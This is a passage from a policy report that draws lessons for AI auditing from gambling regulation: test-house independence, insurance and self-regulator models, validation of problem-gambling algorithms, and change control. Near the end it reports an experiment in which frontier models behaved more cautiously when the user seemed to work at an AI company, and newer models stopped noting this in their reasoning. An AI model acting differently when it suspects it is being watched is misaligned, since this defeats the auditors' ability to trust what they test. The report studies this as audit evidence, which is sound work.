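Manufacturers have complained more about time than money. At a public workshop in 2023, the inventor John Acres said that field trials often took six to 24 months and that the Board needed four to 12 weeks to certify each modification (The Nevada Independent's *Regulators told Nevada ‘is no longer the gold standard’*). A trade association for equipment makers told the same workshop that products developed in Nevada often reached customers in other states first. Vixio reported that the association wanted private laboratories to do all the testing.

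These witnesses had an interest in faster approval, but Acres also said that all new products have flaws and that field trials reveal many of them. Nevada's trials may have been too slow, but they were finding problems that remained after development and laboratory testing.

The state has since moved towards the industry's position. Guidelines issued in 2024 provide for testing or inspection within 90 days of an application (Vixio's *Nevada Issues New Guidelines For Gaming Technology Approvals*). The Nevada Gaming Control Board will rely on private laboratories' results "to the fullest extent possible", according to the law firm Lewis Roca's *Nevada Gaming Control Board Issues Gaming Technology Approval Guidelines*. The Board's *Gaming Lab Industry Notices* also list a one-day evaluation for slot machine modifications.

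Some of the delay may have come from the technical standards rather than from who did the testing. Marquez (2026), in *Nevada regulators confirm sweeping revisions to technical standards will take effect next month*, reported that the industry had long complained about complex standards, some of them out of date and spread across several sources. A consolidated version takes effect on 13 December 2026. A public laboratory for AI could easily get the blame for delays caused by badly written rules.

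### A small pool of assessors

The British list of approved test houses had 17 entries in June 2024, but six were companies in one group, Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), and two belonged to another, BMM. By 2026, the list had fallen to 14. GLI grew partly by buying competitors. It acquired the assets of Technical Systems Testing in 2010 and NMi Gaming in 2017, according to press releases cited in *The Role and Influence of Test Houses in Gambling Regulation and Markets* (Casey, 2022).

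Casey argues that regulators, operators and software suppliers all rely on test houses, which depend commercially on the gambling market, and that this raises questions about capture and independence. Test houses also help write the rules. GLI and its new subsidiary, for example, published their own standard for online gambling in 2011. None of this is evidence that a laboratory has passed an unfair game, but GLI presumably knows that a regulator that withdrew its approval would have to find another test house for GLI's customers.

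The same few people also move between regulators, laboratories and manufacturers. Mike Dreitzer, who became chairman of Nevada's Board in June 2025, had run an equipment manufacturer and had earlier been chief operating officer of the test laboratory BMM Americas, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. One of his first acts was to change the Board's laboratory procedures to speed up approvals (The Nevada Independent's *New Nevada gaming board chairman knows the importance of getting technology OK'd*). Someone with his background knows where time gets wasted, but may also be inclined to see the problem as manufacturers do.

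AI will have even fewer qualified assessors at first, and many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. A lifetime ban on auditing a former employer would exclude many of them. Nevada's rule, which bars people for a year from assessing the particular products they worked on, is more realistic, although a year is short if the auditor still owns shares in the company.

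### Who pays, and who chooses

In Britain, the licensee picks a test house from the approved list and pays it. A company whose game fails could try another test house, but the Gambling Commission says that in practice a product stays with the same one because of the cost and scheduling involved. A company can still choose a lenient test house from the start, and test houses know they may lose future work if they are strict.

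Let *V* be the value of a client's future business, *q* the chance that the client leaves after a failed test, *L* the cost to the test house if it is caught passing a bad product, and *d* the chance of being caught. Leniency pays when

*qV* > *dL*

Suppose *V* is £1 million, *q* is 10% and *L* is £5 million. Failing the product costs the test house £100,000 on average, so leniency is more profitable unless the chance of being caught is above 2%. Most professionals don't make decisions this way, but firms that do may win more clients.

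A regulator can raise *d* by retesting a sample of products, or raise *L* by making revocation a credible threat. It can also reduce *q* almost to zero by choosing the assessor itself. The table compares how far existing schemes use these measures.

| Assessor | Who approves it? | Who chooses it? | Who pays? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British test house | The regulator | The licensee, from a list | The licensee |
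| British security auditor | No one in advance | The operator | Presumably the operator |
| Nevada private laboratory | The Board | The manufacturer or operator | The manufacturer or operator |
| Nevada's Technology Division | It is part of the regulator | No one can choose another | The manufacturer |
| RG Check in Ontario | The province names it in operators' contracts | No one can choose another | Presumably the operator |
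| Illinois AI auditor | No one | The developer | The developer |

A Nevada manufacturer pays the state for its review but cannot switch to another reviewer if it dislikes the result. A company's freedom to choose its assessor is therefore more worrying than its paying for the assessment, and a legislature can remove that freedom without using public money to fund assessments.

The Responsible Gambling Council is in a similar position in Ontario, but it has other ties to the industry. *RGC's Annual Report* for 2024–25 mentions support from Ontario's health ministry and a continuing partnership with the Ontario Lottery and Gaming Corporation, a public body that sells gambling. The year before, industry leaders increased their funding for the council's work on gambling marketing, according to Canadian Gaming Business' *Responsible Gambling Council explains how it drives change with action*.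 The summary of the 2024–25 report gives no amounts, so it is unclear how much the council depends on each source.

The Responsible Gambling Council completed 75 accreditations that year, for 31 venues and 44 online sites, some of them outside Canada. Where its RG Check accreditation is voluntary, the council has a reason to keep operators content. When a site falls short, the council's staff also "work closely with the operator" on improvements before reassessing it, so they judge a programme they helped to shape.

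The accreditation panel is the main safeguard. The Responsible Gambling Council's *The RG Check Accreditation Panel* lists two members, one of whom reviews each case. Peter Sinclair was chief sustainability officer at the mining company Barrick Gold. Dan Perrins, a former social worker, headed Saskatchewan's public service. Their biographies mention no work in the gambling industry, which is good for independence, but they also mention no work in software or addiction research. The panel therefore probably has to trust the staff on whether a casino's algorithm would spot a gambler at risk of harm. An AI accreditation panel would need at least one member who understood the evaluation results well enough to challenge the staff's interpretation.

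### Insurance instead of hired auditors

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the legal scholar Weil (2026) compares letting developers choose their auditors to the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, which pressured the agencies to give generous ratings. Weil expects competition to put the same pressure on independent verification organisations (IVOs). He applies this criticism to the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026 as the successor to the Great American AI Act draft, and to Connecticut's pilot, which lets the state approve up to five IVOs.

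Supporters of IVOs reply that the government can revoke the licence of any that is too lenient. Weil answers that officials would need enough expertise to second-guess the IVOs' technical judgments, and that a government with such expertise would have much less reason to outsource the work. This is his strongest point, but he overstates it. A regulator needs fewer experts to recheck one audit in ten than to conduct all ten, and it needs hardly any to assign auditors by lottery from an approved list.

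Weil would replace the hired auditor with an insurer. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and an insurer that underestimated the risk would lose money on claims. The insurer could hire the same specialists an IVO would and make cover conditional on safety improvements. In 1894, fire insurers backed the testing body now called Underwriters Laboratories because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned buildings down. Car insurers fund crash-prevention ratings in the United States for a similar reason. The government would mainly set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay.

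Insurers have priced new risks, including satellite launches and nuclear reactors, by charging more where the evidence was thin. But their record with computer security is mixed. Thomas writes in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) that cyber insurers took decades to reduce their customers' risks, and did so mostly through basic measures such as prompt software updates.

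Catastrophes are the larger problem. Thomas notes that the whole pool of private US nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but an insurer with a $500 million limit expects to pay only $500,000. Its premium would therefore reflect 0.5% of that expected harm.

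Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect such risks. He proposes making insurers publish their risk assessments, holding them liable for false ones, and keeping targeted public oversight of the most extreme risks. He also argues that the measures that prevent ordinary claims, such as better containment and monitoring, reduce catastrophic risk as well. That is plausible for an incident like the Hugging Face breach, but less convincing for biological weapons, where weak safeguards might produce no claims before the first disaster. Insurance would be a useful addition to audits, but it can't replace them for the dangers the Illinois act was written to address.

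### A self-regulator for AI companies

Thomas, a Harvard law student, prefers a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Every US brokerage firm must belong to FINRA, which writes rules, examines its more than 3,000 members and can fine or expel them. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve major rule changes and has 60 days to reverse minor ones, which take effect at once.

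For AI, the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry association, would become the self-regulator. Congress would make membership compulsory for frontier developers and create an agency to supervise the forum. The forum could audit developers directly or set rules for outside auditors, and it could pay specialists market wages. Careful testing would not put any developer at a competitive disadvantage, because all of them would have to do it.

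The main weakness is that this protects developers from each other better than it protects the public from developers as a group. Developers would share an interest in cheap audits and high thresholds. Thomas mentions the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, when Nasdaq dealers were found to be avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their margins wide. The SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on governing boards. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, each with a board seat alongside independent directors.

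Thomas replies that a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000, and that developers already influence policy through lobbying that the public can't see. Both points are fair, but they depend on a supervising agency skilled and confident enough to overrule the industry. If Congress could create one, it could also have the agency assign the auditors. The self-regulator would be more useful for writing and updating test methods, where developers' knowledge matters most, than for deciding whether its own members had passed.

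### Tests for a public body

There is a good case for having government staff run a few tests themselves. A proper test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon requires people who know which answers would work, and a private firm that holds those answers becomes a target for theft. Government specialists can have security clearances and use classified information, and they don't depend on keeping developers as clients.

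The objections are about capacity. Thomas argues that government rules on hiring and pay make it hard to recruit people who understand frontier models, and Nevada's manufacturers would add that public laboratories are slow. Charging developers fees could solve part of the recruitment problem. At Nevada's hourly rate, ten specialists working full time for five weeks would cost a developer $400,000. Even at five times that rate, the bill would be $2 million, or 0.4% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered by the Illinois act.

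Nevada's current arrangement suggests a way to limit the delay. Private auditors could do most of the testing using methods the public body had approved, while the body's own staff ran the most sensitive tests and repeated a sample of the rest. A 90-day limit like Nevada's would give developers some certainty, but the law would have to specify what happens if the government misses it. Automatic permission to release might be acceptable for a minor update, but a developer should have to wait for a decision if its model may have crossed a threshold for weapons capabilities.

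## Testing whether player-protection algorithms work

Even an independent and well-qualified assessor needs a test to apply. Harm to a customer has no target figure like a slot game's return to player, so researchers check player-protection algorithms against substitutes for harm, such as a questionnaire score. A good result means that the software finds the right people. Establishing whether those people are better off once the casino contacts them takes a different kind of study.

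### How developers build and check an algorithm

A developer starts with account data, such as deposits, bets and withdrawals, and turns it into predictors, such as the number of deposits per day or the average session length. Each past customer also needs a label, usually yes or no, that stands in for harm. A learning program then works out how to combine the predictors into a score that is high for customers with a "yes". The developer tests the model on customers left out of this training, because a model can do very well on the people it was trained on and badly on everyone else.

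In *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling Among a Sample*, Auer and Griffiths (2026) followed these steps with customers of a North American gambling site. The label came from the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), nine questions on topics such as chasing losses and betting more than one can afford. Scores run from 0 to 27, and 8 or more indicates problem gambling. After removing people who answered in under a minute or played only lotteries, the researchers had 963 players, of whom 168 scored 8 or more. They trained five kinds of model on 80% of the players, using the 30 days of play before the questionnaire, and tested the models on the other 20%.

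| Model | Problem gamblers it found | Flags that were right | Players it classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 52% | 23% | 67% |
| Decision tree | 31% | 24% | 75% |
| Random forest | 10% | 27% | 82% |
| Support vector machine | 3% | 17% | 83% |
| Gradient boosting | 17% | 36% | 83% |

Accuracy, in the last column, is the least useful figure here. About 83% of the players were not problem gamblers, so a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 83% of the time. The support vector machine matched that score while missing 97% of the problem gamblers. Spain's accuracy figure for its official model has the same weakness.

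Researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC) instead, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen problem gambler a higher score than a randomly chosen other player. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression did best in this study, with 0.789. The AUC is convenient for comparing models because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but a casino has to choose a threshold to decide which players to phone. *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm* (Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka) advises using other measures when problem gamblers are a small minority of the data, as they almost always are.

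The test group was also small. It contained a fifth of the 963 players, or about 193 people, of whom about 33 would have been problem gamblers, so the 52% represents only about 17 people. Michael Auer works for Neccton, which sells a system of this kind, although these results would do little to help sell it.

### What stands in for harm

A questionnaire's answers come directly from the person affected, which is an advantage. But people understate their problems, and some click through without reading. Of the 2,130 players in Auer and Griffiths' original sample, 677 scored zero, and 201 of those answered all nine questions in less than a minute. The people with the worst gambling problems may also be the least willing to fill in a casino's survey.

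Self-exclusion, where customers bar themselves from gambling, is easier to use because the operator already has a record of it for every account, but it is a noisy label. In a study of 7,732 self-excluded customers cited by Auer and Griffiths, half of those who chose a six-month ban had opened their accounts less than a week before, and almost a fifth had gambled for less than 24 hours. Many people with serious gambling problems never exclude themselves, so a model trained on this label is given them as examples of safe customers.

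Other researchers try to predict a risk score that the operator or its software has already assigned. A model can reproduce such a score almost perfectly and still miss everyone the original system missed. A clinical diagnosis, which Spain uses, is better evidence of harm but tends to come late.

Most of these labels have a timing problem. Marionneau and colleagues reviewed 31 academic studies and found that most of the models identified harm that had already happened.

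Self-exclusion at least has a date, so researchers can restrict a model to data from before it. Raab (2026) did this at the University of Hohenheim in *Regelbasierte Einblicke in die Vorhersage von Spielerselbstsperren beim virtuellen Automatenspiel*, using 7,648 online slot accounts from the German state of Schleswig-Holstein. The owners of 731 accounts had excluded themselves at least once. Raab used 14 days of play from each account and 47 possible predictors.

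On average, players who later excluded themselves made 8.1 deposits in the two weeks, compared with 2.4 for the others, and deposited €511 rather than €117. Their last recorded balance averaged €2.40, compared with €31.60, so they had typically played until almost nothing was left. But the two groups overlapped a lot. The standard deviation of the amount self-excluders deposited was €1,070, about twice the average, which means that a few very large depositors raised the average and many of the rest deposited much less.

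Raab's main model used XGBoost, the same method as Spain's 2025 draft, and is hard for a person to follow. He therefore trained small decision trees, with no more than three levels of yes-or-no questions, to imitate it. The trees agreed closely with the model and relied mainly on the number of deposits, the deposit limit, the last balance, the length of breaks and the player's wins and losses. An assessor could read such a tree in a minute and consider whether its rules make sense. But the tree only approximates the model, and the model could still be wrong about who needs help.

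*Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors* (Heirene, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) matched the account records of 1,470 customers of two betting sites in Australia to their answers on the Problem Gambling Severity Index. Models that used only account data had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.75, and six months of data worked no better than 30 days. Adding a few survey answers raised the AUC to between 0.76 and 0.85. Most of the improvement came from asking people how satisfied they were with their gambling and how many gambling accounts they held. An operator can't see a customer's losses at other sites, but it could ask how many accounts they have.

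### Which signs have evidence behind them

The largest recent review of such signs is *AI and player risk identification and response* (Ghaharian, Soligo and Bischoff, 2025), which the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV) produced for the Massachusetts Gaming Commission. It covers 68 studies. Researchers tried to predict a label related to harm in 43 of them and described patterns of play in the other 25. The reviewers found 65 indicators and scored each from 0 to 10, based on the number and quality of the studies that used it. The average score is 5.

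The next table applies these scores to Maria's bad week in May.

| What Maria did | Closest entry in the review | Appearances in studies | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deposited £340 in one night | Amount deposited | 22 | 6.5 |
| Made four deposits that night | Number of deposits | 20 | 6.4 |
| Played until four in the morning | Time of day | 16 | 4.7 |
| Removed her deposit limit | Use of responsible gambling tools | 30, across four indicators | 4.2 |
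| Asked staff about her next bonus | Contact with customer service | 1 | 2.8 |

Payment data have the best support, and the four highest-scoring indicators all concern deposits or withdrawals. Contact from the customer is on both the British and European lists, but only one of the 68 studies included it. The European standard's "speed of play" scores slightly below average, at 4.7.

A low score is a weak reason to drop an indicator. Ghaharian and colleagues note that academics may not be able to get the data for some indicators. Staff also don't need a statistical model to recognise a problem when a customer tells them the rent money has gone. The scores don't measure how much each indicator adds to a prediction, since most models combine many indicators. Regulators can reasonably use the scores to decide where to commission research, and to insist that every operator at least analyses deposits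 well.

The studies vary in quality. Of the 43 predictive studies, the reviewers rated the performance of 14 as weak, for example because the AUC was 0.65 or lower. In 13, the researchers reported too few measures of error, and in 15 they chose their indicators arbitrarily or did not explain the choice clearly.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even a fairly good algorithm produces mostly false alarms when few customers are at risk. Suppose a casino has 100,000 customers, 3% of whom are at risk. Its software detects 80% of the at-risk customers and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

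| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 2,400 | 9,700 | 12,100 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 87,300 | 87,900 |
| Total | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |

Only 2,400 of the 12,100 flags are right, or about one in five. In general, if *p* is the share of customers at risk, *d* the share of them that the software detects and *f* the share of other customers it wrongly flags, then

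share of flags that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

To make half the flags right without detecting fewer people, the casino would have to cut *f* from 10% to about 2.5%.

The same software looks much better in a test with equal numbers of at-risk customers and others. It would flag 800 of 1,000 people at risk and 100 of 1,000 others, so 89% of its flags would be right. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure. An assessor should therefore ask what share of the test customers were at risk, and recalculate the percentage of correct flags for the casino's actual customers. Auer and Griffiths' results imply that their logistic regression wrongly flagged about 30% of the players who were not problem gamblers. In a casino where 3% of customers were at risk, only about one in 20 of its flags would be right.

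Repeated testing produces more false alarms. If the software ran every month and its errors were independent, a customer with no problem would have a 72% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a year (1 − 0.9¹²). The real figure would probably be lower, because the software would tend to flag the same big spenders each time.

How much these false flags matter depends on what the casino does next. Phoning all 12,100 flagged customers for 20 minutes each would take about 4,000 hours, less than a year's work for three full-time staff. Closing all their accounts would shut out 9,700 people who were not at risk. A call can also serve as a second test. If staff correctly recognised 80% of the customers at risk and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, 1,920 people at risk and 970 who were not would remain flagged, so two-thirds of the remaining flags would be right. But staff would also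 wrongly clear 480 people who needed help, and the calculation holds only if the calls give staff information that the software didn't have.

Missed customers are harder to count than false alarms. In the example, the software missed 600 people among the 87,900 it did not flag, so a survey of 1,000 unflagged customers would find about seven of them. Regulators who want a reliable detection rate will have to pay for large surveys or make operators pay for them. Some evidence suggests that operators miss many customers with gambling problems. Marionneau and colleagues cite an evaluation of two groups of sports bettors in which fewer than 1% ever crossed any of the risk thresholds, well below most estimates of the share of online gamblers who have problems.

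### Secret systems and a published one

Most of these studies are about models that academics built. Casinos often use commercial systems, which outsiders know little about. Marionneau and colleagues looked at 11 systems from gambling companies and software suppliers but could not assess them systematically because the public descriptions were general or promotional. Ghaharian and colleagues left commercial systems out of their review for the same reason.

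The promotional material does give an assessor some reasons for caution. One supplier lets its clients decide which behaviour counts as a problem. Another, BetBuddy, offers a system that sorts customers for protective interventions and also for promotions and retention. An assessor should find out what happens to a customer who qualifies for both protection and marketing, such as a heavy loser who has just stopped playing.

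Suppliers have legitimate reasons for some secrecy, because competitors could copy a published model and operators might learn how to keep customers' scores down without protecting them. But neither reason justifies hiding the error rates. The UNLV reviewers suggest that regulators consider requiring operators to report errors, submit to independent audits and meet standards for explaining their systems.

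France's gambling regulator, the Autorité nationale des jeux (ANJ), has gone further and published an entire algorithm. ANJ's *Algorithme d'identification des joueurs excessifs* (2026) gives the formulas for 23 indicators in five groups, which cover a player's finances, frequency of play, gambling activity, use of limits, and account history. Each group gets a score from 0 to roughly 100, and the total is

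(10 × finances + frequency + activity + limits + 3 × accounts) / 10

A total of 24 counts as excessive gambling. A player can reach it on finances alone, whereas someone who scored 100 for constantly changing limits and zero for everything else would total only 10. ANJ chose these weights partly because its validation work showed that finances were the best predictor, which fits the UNLV findings.

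One of the financial indicators measures bursts of deposits. For every three consecutive deposits within 24 hours, it adds 2 × (1 − *t*/24), where *t* is the number of hours between the first and the third. Suppose Maria made her four deposits at 11 p.m., midnight, 2 a.m. and 3 a.m. The first three and the last three each span three hours, so each set adds 1.75, for a total of 3.5. Her usual Friday deposits add nothing. Anyone with her account data could check this result, which would be impossible if the system were secret.

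ANJ receives account data from every licensed online operator, and it has run the algorithm on the data from all of them. ANJ (2026) reported that 600,000 players, or 8.7% of those registered, were highly likely to be problem gamblers in the second half of 2025. These players produced 60% of operators' revenue after paying out winnings. Operators themselves identified 89,000 excessive gamblers in 2025, up from 31,000 in 2024.

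Some of that gap may come from false alarms by the algorithm. ANJ checked it against a Canadian problem gambling questionnaire, with a committee of researchers supervising, but left the results for a separate publication. Without the error rates, nobody can tell how many of the 600,000 the operators should have found. ANJ has made the more cautious demand that operators quickly identify the 300,000 clearest cases, which is still more than three times as many as they identified in 2025.

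Operators don't have to use the formula, but from 2027 ANJ can compare their numbers with its own. This gives them a reason to game the formula. A casino could encourage customers to make one deposit of €340 instead of four smaller ones, which would lower their scores without reducing their losses. ANJ will need to keep checking the formula against new questionnaire answers, or the formula may gradually stop measuring harm.

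### Does a flag help the customer?

The best evidence on what happens after a casino contacts a customer comes from Norway. *Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) reports a 12-month follow-up of a randomised trial at Norsk Tipping, the state gambling company. The researchers sorted customers from the top 0.5% by annual spending into 1,003 groups of three, matched by age, sex and losses. They assigned one customer in each group to a phone call with feedback on their spending, one to a letter with similar feedback, and one to no contact.

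The main measure was theoretical loss, which is what a customer would lose on average given their stakes and the games they chose. Someone who stakes £1,000 on slots that pay back an average of 95% of stakes has a theoretical loss of £50, whatever they actually won or lost. Among the 596 groups in which customers received the call or letter as planned, theoretical loss fell by 30% after a call, 13% after a letter and 7% with no contact. Calls also did better than no contact when the researchers counted everyone assigned to a call, whether or not they received it. More than 93% of the customers were still with the company a year later, so operators have less reason to fear that a call will drive people away.

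A study with no comparison group would have overstated the call's effect by including the 7% fall that occurred without any contact.

A later study led by Jakob Jonsson has this weakness. According to Landauer, who summarised it for a US problem gambling organisation, it covered 4,752 Norsk Tipping customers selected for calls between 2022 and 2024, some because a player-tracking system had flagged them. Of these, 57% completed a call, and their gambling fell by small to medium amounts over the next 12 weeks. It fell more among customers new to the high-risk category than among those who had been in it a long time. Calls may work better early on, but customers new to the category are also the most likely to return to their usual level of gambling without a call.

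Nearly 44% of customers lowered their loss limit during the call, and they cut back on gambling more than the others did. This doesn't show that lower limits work, because people who agree to a lower limit probably already want to gamble less.

*Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator* (Hakansson, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,420 customers whom the Swedish operator Svenska Spel reached by phone with 1,504 it could not reach. Over the next four weeks, 10% of the customers reached set limits and 11% excluded themselves, compared with 5% and 8% of those not reached. Customers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed from the start. Self-exclusion is also an ambiguous measure, because a rise in it counts as a success here, while researchers who build prediction models treat it as a sign of harm.

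The evidence on automated messages is less independent. Auer and Griffiths cite several of their own studies in which personalised messages about losses, playing time or late-night play reduced spending. The letter in the Norwegian trial, a rough guide to what impersonal contact can achieve, lowered theoretical loss by only six percentage points more than no contact did.

None of these studies directly tests the sequence regulators rely on, in which an algorithm flags a customer and the operator's response then reduces harm. The 2020 Norwegian trial selected people by spending, so it may have included wealthy people who were happy with their gambling. The University of Bergen's *Effects of Proactive Call to Customers of Norsk Rikstoto*, a trial now under way, comes closer. It takes customers whom the horse-betting company's algorithm has flagged for potential gambling problems, randomly assigns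 them to receive a call or not, and tracks their gambling for up to 180 days. It began in February 2026 with a planned 195 participants and is due to finish at the end of December. With two equal groups, a trial of this size can reliably detect only an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could miss a modest benefit.

Each of these trials also measures gambling with only one company. A customer who spends 30% less at Norsk Tipping may be gambling the money elsewhere, and the figures don't show whether customers' debts or sleep improved.

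In the earlier example, the casino could help more people by getting more of them to complete a call than by improving detection. The software flags 2,400 of the 3,000 people at risk. If 57% of those flagged complete a call, as in Norway, that leaves 1,368. If the call makes a lasting difference to one in three of them, which is a guess, the casino helps 456 people, or 15% of those at risk. Raising the software's detection rate from 80% to 90% would help 57 more people. Raising the share who complete a call from 57% to 80% would instead help 184 more.

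Operators' plans suggest that the response gets too little attention. *What do they say they are doing?*, an analysis of Swedish operators' duty-of-care plans, scored the plans on how actively operators engage with customers beyond what the rules explicitly require. About two-thirds scored below 2, nine scored 0 and only one scored 4. One low-scoring plan was to email customers who set a deposit limit above 10,000 kronor a month.

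Regulators could get better evidence without denying help to anyone in obvious trouble. They could have operators randomly assign flagged customers to receive either a call or a message, or call a random selection of customers just below the threshold for being flagged. Researchers would then follow both groups for a year and ask about debts and well-being as well as gambling.

### The same tests for AI safeguards

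Base rates are an even bigger problem for software that looks for misuse of an AI model. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, and that a filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In ten million conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 real attempts and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be right. A developer might still find the filter worthwhile, because a single missed attempt could do so much harm. But an auditor who saw only results from a test set in which half the conversations were attacks would not know how many false alarms the staff handled, or how carefully they could review each flag.

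AI evaluators also measure substitutes for harm. They can't let anyone build a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps, so they score the model's answers to questions or its performance on harmless tasks that need similar skills. If a company uses its own model to grade the answers, the result may be circular, as it is when an algorithm predicts the casino's own risk score.

AI models are also harder to test than slot games because a model may respond differently depending on who seems to be asking, while a slot game pays back the same share whoever is playing. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) describes an experiment in which the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the apparent user. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer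 more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder to notice.

Auditors should both sample real use and run staged tests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling random conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Samples of real use can show how often a known problem occurs and whether the test results were too favourable, while auditors can use staged tests to look for problems that no user has run into yet.

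Whether anyone can repeat a test depends largely on who holds the data. Raab could study four German operators because a state ministry supplied their records, and ANJ can run its formula on the whole French online market because operators must send it their data. Heirene and colleagues published their code but not their data, so other researchers can check the method but can't reproduce the result. Frontier developers hold the logs of how people use their models, and auditors see only what the law or the company allows. A legislature could require developers to keep the logs, test results and grading instructions behind each safety claim so that an auditor could rerun the analysis.

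Publishing everything, as ANJ did, would be riskier for AI because test questions have to stay confidential. But developers could safely publish much of the test information that is missing for commercial gambling software, including how many cases they tested, what share were real attacks, how many attacks the safeguard missed and how many harmless requests it blocked.

These tests also require people who know how to design them, and few people do. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work.

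AI auditors can test safeguards by removing them for some users, whereas gambling researchers can't ethically withhold help from people in serious trouble. An auditor could recruit 40 skilled testers, randomly give half of them a model with its safeguards and half the same model without them, and set everyone a harmless task that the safeguards should block. If 16 of the 20 testers without safeguards succeeded, compared with four of the 20 with them, the auditor would have direct evidence of how much the safeguards helped against people of that skill. A more determined attacker with months to spend might still get through.

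## Keeping an assessment valid when the system changes

An assessor's findings apply only to the version tested, and software companies change their products often. Requiring a new outside test for every change would make a casino wait for a laboratory before fixing a misaligned button, but requiring none after the first would mean a company could pass with one product and sell another. Britain's Gambling Commission classifies changes to games as major or minor and requires a new outside test only for major ones.

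### Major and minor changes

A change is major if it may affect the fairness of a game. The Gambling Commission's examples include any change to the random number generator, to the scaling and mapping that turn its numbers into outcomes, or to the game's underlying rules, such as its prizes. After a major change, an approved test house must retest the game before the new version goes live. Every other change is minor, and the company can release it after its own testing.

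| Update | Class | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuilding the lists of symbols so that the game runs faster | Major | The rules stayed the same, but the software that applies them changed |
| Correcting the winnings in a rarely reached bonus round | Major | The original release had applied the rules wrongly |
| Changing the format of sound files for a new version of Apple's iOS | Minor | The game's logic and maths stayed the same |
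| Changing the colour of a character's hat because image rights are expiring | Minor | Only the artwork changed |
| Fixing several display faults at once, including in a bonus round | Minor, but a close call | The faults were mostly visual, and a company in doubt should consult the original test house |

The developer rebuilt the symbol lists only to reduce the load on the processor. The change is still major because the classification depends on what a change may affect, not on its purpose.

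Display faults are hard to classify because they can affect what a player is owed. In October 2020, a Paddy Power customer named Corrine Durber spun an online jackpot wheel, and her screen showed a win of almost £1.1 million. The random number generator had awarded her £20,265.14, but a coding error made the wheel point to the wrong prize. Babayemi explains in *Game error leads to a million-pound win* that the High Court awarded her the larger sum in 2025, partly because the game's own rules said the wheel on the screen determined the prize. A developer could easily have treated a change to that wheel as cosmetic.

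Some changes affect hundreds of games at once. When a company updates a random number generator or the platform its games run on, the Gambling Commission requires it to have a representative sample of the games retested, including games of every type and generation. A game that moves to a new channel, such as a mobile app, usually needs outside tests only of its display and controls.

British companies classify their own changes, in consultation with their test houses. In Ontario, under AGCO's *Gaming Device Control Programs*, the regulator decides case by case whether a change to important parts of slot machine software needs an independent review, based on the number and complexity of the changes. This removes the company's temptation to call a change minor, but the regulator needs enough technical staff to decide quickly.

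### How the annual audit checks the sorting

Britain introduced the present system in September 2016. Until then, companies often had to retest even minor updates before release. According to the law firm Woods Whur, the Commission recognised that the new distinction would increase the risk of inadequate fairness testing, and proposed an annual audit to address it. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling* (2017), an official review of the costs, found that the change affected 18 operators and would save them about £400,000 a year in total. The operators preferred an annual audit to constant retesting.

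The audit depends on good records. For every change to a game, the Gambling Commission expects the company to record what it changed, whether it classed the change as major or minor, why, and which manager authorised it. Once a year, a test house takes a random sample of these updates and checks whether each one needed an outside test. It also checks that the company followed its change controls and monitors its games properly. The company may correct any problems the audit finds, but the final report to the Gambling Commission must still include them.

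A random sample can easily miss a few bad decisions. If a company made 200 updates in a year and wrongly classed four of them as minor, an auditor who checked 20 would have only a 35% chance of seeing any of the four. The testing strategy sets no sample size. It also doesn't appear to require a different test house for the audit, so a test house might check its own advice. Because the audit report is due four weeks after the audited year ends, a wrongly classed update could be live for almost 13 months before the Commission hears of it.

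Auditing a sample of updates gives companies a reason to classify them honestly as major or minor, since they can't predict which ones the auditor will pick. An auditor could improve the odds of catching harmful misclassifications by sampling mainly from minor updates that changed the game's code, because wrongly classing a change as major only costs the company money.

### Monitoring games after release

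Companies must also watch how their games perform with real customers. Live return to player (RTP) monitoring compares a game's actual RTP with the intended one. Luck makes the two differ, so the company has to work out how large a difference is suspicious.

For a game with £1 spins, a 95% RTP and a standard deviation of £5 per spin, the measured return after *n* spins should fall within this distance of 95% nineteen times in twenty:

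margin = 1.96 × £5 / √*n*

| Spins | Margin around 95% |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 9.8 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 3.1 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 percentage point |
| 4,000,000 | 0.5 percentage points |

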